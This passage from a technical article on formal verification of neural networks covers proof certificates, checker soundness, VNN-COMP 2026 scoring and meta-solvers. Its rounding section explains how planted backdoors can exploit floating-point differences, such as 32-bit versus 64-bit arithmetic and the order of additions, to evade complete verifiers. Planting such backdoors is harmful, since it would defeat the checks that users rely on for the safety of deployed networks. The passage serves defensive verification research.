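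The first row also uses the limit a₂ ≤ 2. Neuron 2 has no fixed phase in that leaf, so adding equations cannot produce this limit, and the certificate includes it as a lemma with its own proof. Equation B gives z₂ ≤ 2, and a ReLU's output cannot exceed a positive upper limit on its input. The checker accepts such a rule only if it is on a fixed list. It also confirms that the root of the tree matches the query and that the two branches of every split cover both phases.

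Marabou may tighten thousands of bounds during a search, and storing a proof for each would use too much memory. It instead keeps two vectors per variable, one for the current lower bound and one for the current upper bound, and updates them as the bounds improve. Certificates can still be huge, because they need a leaf for every case the solver closed. If every true property had a certificate of polynomial size, NP would equal coNP, which would settle a major open problem.

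### What certificates cost

The 2022 paper tested the method on four properties of the 45 ACAS Xu networks. Marabou returned "unsatisfiable" for 113 of the 180 queries, and its certificates for these had 1.46 million leaves in total. The checker accepted 97 certificates completely. It rejected a total of 77 leaves in the other 16, probably because of rounding errors.

Isac's team then gave the 77 leaves to the SMT solver cvc5, which confirmed every one in under 20 seconds. Marabou's answers were therefore right even where its proofs were flawed. A leaf is much easier for an SMT solver than a whole network, because many of its phases are already fixed. The team suggests combining solvers this way more widely, using a fast verifier for most of the problem and a precise solver for the small parts that cause numerical trouble.

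Writing certificates added 5.7% to the running time on average, and checking one took 66.5% less time than solving the query. The real overhead was probably higher, because the team had to switch off some of Marabou's bound-tightening methods, which could not yet produce proofs. The certificates also don't cover Marabou's preprocessing, so the checker would miss an error made there.

Isac, Refaeli and colleagues (2025) made the certificates smaller in *Proof Minimization in Neural Network Verification*. The original version stored every lemma as soon as Marabou derived it, whether or not the proof needed it. The new version waits until a leaf closes, finds the bounds that the leaf's contradiction uses, and traces them back through earlier lemmas. In the third row of the table, the contradiction uses only the upper bound on x₁ and the lower bound on y, so that leaf needs no lemma about a₂.

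A second step removes lemmas that a contradiction uses but doesn't need. The first row has a margin of 0.5, so it would still give a contradiction with any limit on a₂ below 2.5. A lemma that tightened that limit from 2.4 to 2 would therefore be unnecessary. The best version of the method reduced proof size by 37% to 82% and checking time by 30% to 88%, depending on the benchmark. It added 7% to 20% to the verifier's running time.

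Another way to get a smaller proof is to verify a smaller network. *Abstraction-Based Proof Production in Formal Verification of Neural Networks* (Elboher, Isac and colleagues, 2025) combines Marabou with CORA, which can merge neurons that have similar bounds. Suppose two neurons always output between 2 and 2.1, and a neuron in the next layer subtracts one output from the other. CORA can delete both and give the next neuron an added constant anywhere between −0.1 and 0.1. The smaller network can then produce every output the original can, and more. The certificate needs one proof that the property holds for the smaller network and another that the merging was valid. The tools first check the property without writing proofs, and produce the certificate only if it holds. The paper presents only a design and leaves its evaluation to future work.

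NeuralSAT's developers have published their own proof format, built around the tree of phases. The checker has to refute each leaf itself, so it repeats more of the computation, but different verifiers can produce certificates in this format.

With any certificate, the user still has to trust the checker. *Towards a Certified Proof Checker for Deep Neural Network Verification* (2023) describes a version of Marabou's checker written in Imandra, a programming language with a built-in theorem prover. This version calculates with exact numbers, which is slower, and offers several modes that trade reliability for speed. *A Certified Proof Checker for Deep Neural Network Verification in Imandra* (2024) uses the theorem prover to prove that the core of the checker is sound. It proves a version of Farkas's theorem stated in polynomials, links it to the original verification query, and provides a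 procedure that converts Marabou's vectors into the new form.

### Rounding in the solver and in the network

Rounding inside a verifier matters most when a property holds or fails by a tiny margin. An error of a billionth can turn −10⁻¹² into a positive number, but not −0.5. In 2021, Jia and Rinard exploited this on ordinary trained networks that had not been tampered with. They looked for images that a complete verifier had declared robust by a very small margin, then found changes within the allowed limit that altered the label when the network actually ran.

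Also in 2021, Zombori and co-authors modified the network itself, adding neurons with weights of such different sizes that the verifier lost a small but decisive term when rounding. As a result, a complete verifier missed a backdoor that changes the network's output when the input contains a secret pattern. Very small random changes to the weights disabled this attack, but Zombori and co-authors expected others to be possible.

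A certificate checked with exact arithmetic would expose a false proof caused by the verifier's own rounding. But it would still be a proof about real numbers, while the deployed network rounds too. Continental's *On the Challenges of Sound Verification of Neural Networks* (2026) describes backdoors that use this difference to recognise where the network is running. One of them relies on the sum

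2²⁴ + 1 − 2²⁴

The sum (2²⁴ + 1) − 2²⁴ equals 1 in both exact and 64-bit arithmetic. In 32-bit arithmetic it equals 0, because 2²⁴ + 1 rounds to 2²⁴. An attacker could feed this sum into a neuron that has no effect when the sum is 1 but changes the network's label when it is 0. The network would then be safe in a 64-bit verifier but unsafe in a product that uses 32-bit arithmetic. Imandra's exact checker would accept the safety proof, which is correct for the real-valued network.

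The order of additions can serve the same purpose. In 64-bit arithmetic, (2⁵³ + 1) + 1 gives 2⁵³, because each 1 is lost to rounding, but (1 + 1) + 2⁵³ gives the exact result, 2⁵³ + 2. Some verifiers try to stay safe by rounding every lower bound down and every upper bound up. If such a verifier adds the numbers in the second order, no rounding occurs and both bounds are 2⁵³ + 2. A deployed network that uses the first order would produce 2⁵³, which is outside those bounds. Bounds that are valid for the exact result can therefore be wrong for the deployed network.

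Someone has to plant these backdoors, so they matter most when the network comes from an untrusted supplier. For an ordinary network, a user can get some protection by proving that the right label's score exceeds every other label's by much more than the usual rounding error. Such a proof doesn't protect against a backdoor designed to amplify rounding errors. A full guarantee would have to cover every order in which the deployed software might add numbers, and graphics processors can change that order from run to run.

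### A stricter check on counterexamples

Rounding can also make it unclear whether a counterexample is valid. In *Finalizing VNN-COMP'25 report*, Wu (2025) told competition entrants that some inputs violated a property on one machine but not on another. The organisers therefore calculated the 2025 results twice, once with a small tolerance and once without.

With a tolerance, one tool could prove a property while another refuted it, and both would count as correct. In the two-neuron network, y never exceeds 2, so a property that forbids outputs of 2.00005 or more is true. But with a tolerance of 0.0001, the input x₁ = 1 and x₂ = 0 would count as a counterexample because its output, 2, is within 0.0001 of the forbidden range.

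In 2026 the organisers removed the tolerance on inputs and limited its effect on outputs. They ran every reported counterexample themselves, using a fixed version of the ONNX Runtime software on a CPU, and classified it as follows:

| Result of the check | For the tool that reported it | For tools that answered "unsatisfiable" |
|---|---|---|
| input allowed, output forbidden | correct | counted as wrong |
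| input allowed, output misses the forbidden region by at most 0.0001 | no penalty | no effect |
| anything else | counted as wrong | no effect |

An input that only comes close to violating the property can therefore no longer discredit a correct proof. Ladner and colleagues describe the rule as a compromise, because an output very close to the boundary can still fall on either side depending on the software or hardware used. Keeping both the same makes the verdict reproducible.

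### Wrong and disputed answers in 2026

The organisers count "unsatisfiable" as correct unless another tool produces a valid counterexample, so they can miss a false proof if the counterexample is hard to find. SoundnessBench, with its hidden counterexamples, can expose such errors, because a tool that reports a proof for one of those queries is certainly wrong. The 2026 version has 60 queries on two networks:

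| Tool | Properties proved | Counterexamples found | Answers marked incorrect |
|---|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN | 14 | 45 | 1 |
| Vibecheck | 14 | 39 | 0 |
| NeuralSAT | 14 | 13 | 8 |
| PyRAT | 14 | 7 | 0 |
| CORA | 14 | 0 | 0 |
| SuperSimple | 11 | 0 | 0 |
| n2v | 0 | 14 | 0 |

CORA found none of the counterexamples, but it avoided false claims, as a sound verifier should. The error by α,β-CROWN was its only one in the regular track.

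The organisers marked 1,135 answers across that track as incorrect. Agate's bug in writing out counterexamples accounts for 955 of them. NeuralSAT had 94, nnenum had 58, and five other tools had 28 in total.

Of NeuralSAT's 94 errors, 86 were on safeNLP, a set of 1,080 queries about two small sentence classifiers. α,β-CROWN and Vibecheck solved the whole set, finding 662 counterexamples and proving the other 418 properties. NeuralSAT correctly proved 390 of those 418, so at most 28 of its safeNLP errors were on true properties. At least 58 were therefore on queries that have a counterexample, and judging by the per-query listing, probably all 86 were.

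On such a query, NeuralSAT may have either claimed a false proof or returned a counterexample that failed the check. The competition report marks both with the same red cross, but invalid counterexamples seem more likely. SuperSimple's plain gradient attack found valid counterexamples to all 662 queries, so if the errors were false proofs, NeuralSAT claimed to prove dozens of properties that are easy to refute. A simpler explanation is that rounding pushed some inputs just outside their allowed range, which violates the stricter rule for inputs. In that case NeuralSAT was right that a counterexample existed, but the one it supplied was invalid.

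That explanation is less convincing for the eight errors on SoundnessBench, where the counterexamples are hard to find and false proofs are a real possibility. The organisers have published each tool's result files, which should show what NeuralSAT answered. Whether the errors were false proofs matters to anyone relying on NeuralSAT's proofs, but the penalty was the same either way. If NeuralSAT had left the 86 safeNLP queries unanswered, it would have finished third instead of fourth.

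ACT proved 200 vision-transformer properties, 77 more than the next best tool, but these proofs are harder to judge. No tool found a counterexample to any of these properties, so the rules count all the proofs as correct. ACT's results on 72 queries about distorted digits are a reason for caution. It proved all 64 true properties but found only one of the eight counterexamples and answered the other seven queries wrongly. A tool that answers "unsatisfiable" too readily would produce this pattern.

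However, those seven errors could also be invalid counterexamples. ACT correctly found 46 of the 47 real counterexamples on ACAS Xu, so it could have claimed a false proof on only one query there. At least two of its three errors on that benchmark must therefore have been invalid counterexamples. ACT's 77 extra proofs may be a real advance or the result of a bug, and the competition had no check that could show which. Marabou's 2022 certificates could not have settled this, because they cover only piecewise-linear functions, and a transformer's softmax is not piecewise linear.

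SobolBox is a clearer example of how the rules can reward unsound answers. Its "unsatisfiable" answers are guesses from samples, yet it received credit for 204 of them. On a set of 21 queries about image generators, it got credit for nine proofs, one more than any other tool, and gave two wrong answers. Ladner and colleagues plan to explore using known answers where they exist, and in the longer term they aim to require a proof with every "unsatisfiable" answer.

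### What this means for meta-solvers

A meta-solver such as Goose can report a false proof if even one of the solvers it combines is unsound. Splitting a query increases the risk, because different solvers may refute different subqueries, and a single false refutation can make the meta-solver miss the only counterexample.

Learned selection can make this problem worse, because a tool that wrongly answers "unsatisfiable" in one second gets an excellent PAR-2 score. A selector trained on the 2026 results would send every vision transformer to ACT, whether or not ACT's proofs are valid. Its developers would need training queries with known answers, such as those in SAT ReLU and SoundnessBench, and would have to remove any tool that fails on them instead of giving it a worse score.

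A meta-solver can accept counterexamples from any tool, however unreliable, if it checks each one, as Goose does. To be sure of the result, it should run the check with the same software and hardware as the final product.

Users of a portfolio can also find errors by comparing its members' answers. If one member reports a proof and another finds a valid counterexample, the first is wrong. The competition catches most false proofs this way. A meta-solver could do the same by continuing to search for counterexamples after a member reports a proof, perhaps until the time limit. This would remove much of the portfolio's speed advantage, so it makes most sense for properties where a mistake would have serious consequences.

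Agreement between verifiers is weaker evidence when they share code, as they often do. α,β-CROWN, SuperSimple and four of Goose's procedures all use auto_LiRPA, so a bug in that library could cause errors in all of them at once. If two verifiers each gave a false proof on 1% of queries, independently, both would be wrong on only one query in 10,000, but a shared bug could make this more common. Agreement is stronger evidence when the verifiers use different methods and different libraries.

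Another test takes little computation and needs no counterexample. ACT runs the network on sample inputs and checks whether each computed value lies within the bounds that its analysis derived. A value outside its bounds reveals a mistake, even if the property is true. A meta-solver could apply this test to any member solver that reports its bounds, but passing doesn't prove the bounds correct, because the samples may miss the inputs that violate them.

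With certificates, a meta-solver could run any verifier, however new or badly tested, without relying on it to be correct. It would accept "unsatisfiable" only when the checker approved the proof. For now, this requirement would exclude many of the fastest methods, including the approximate bounds that PICID cannot use.
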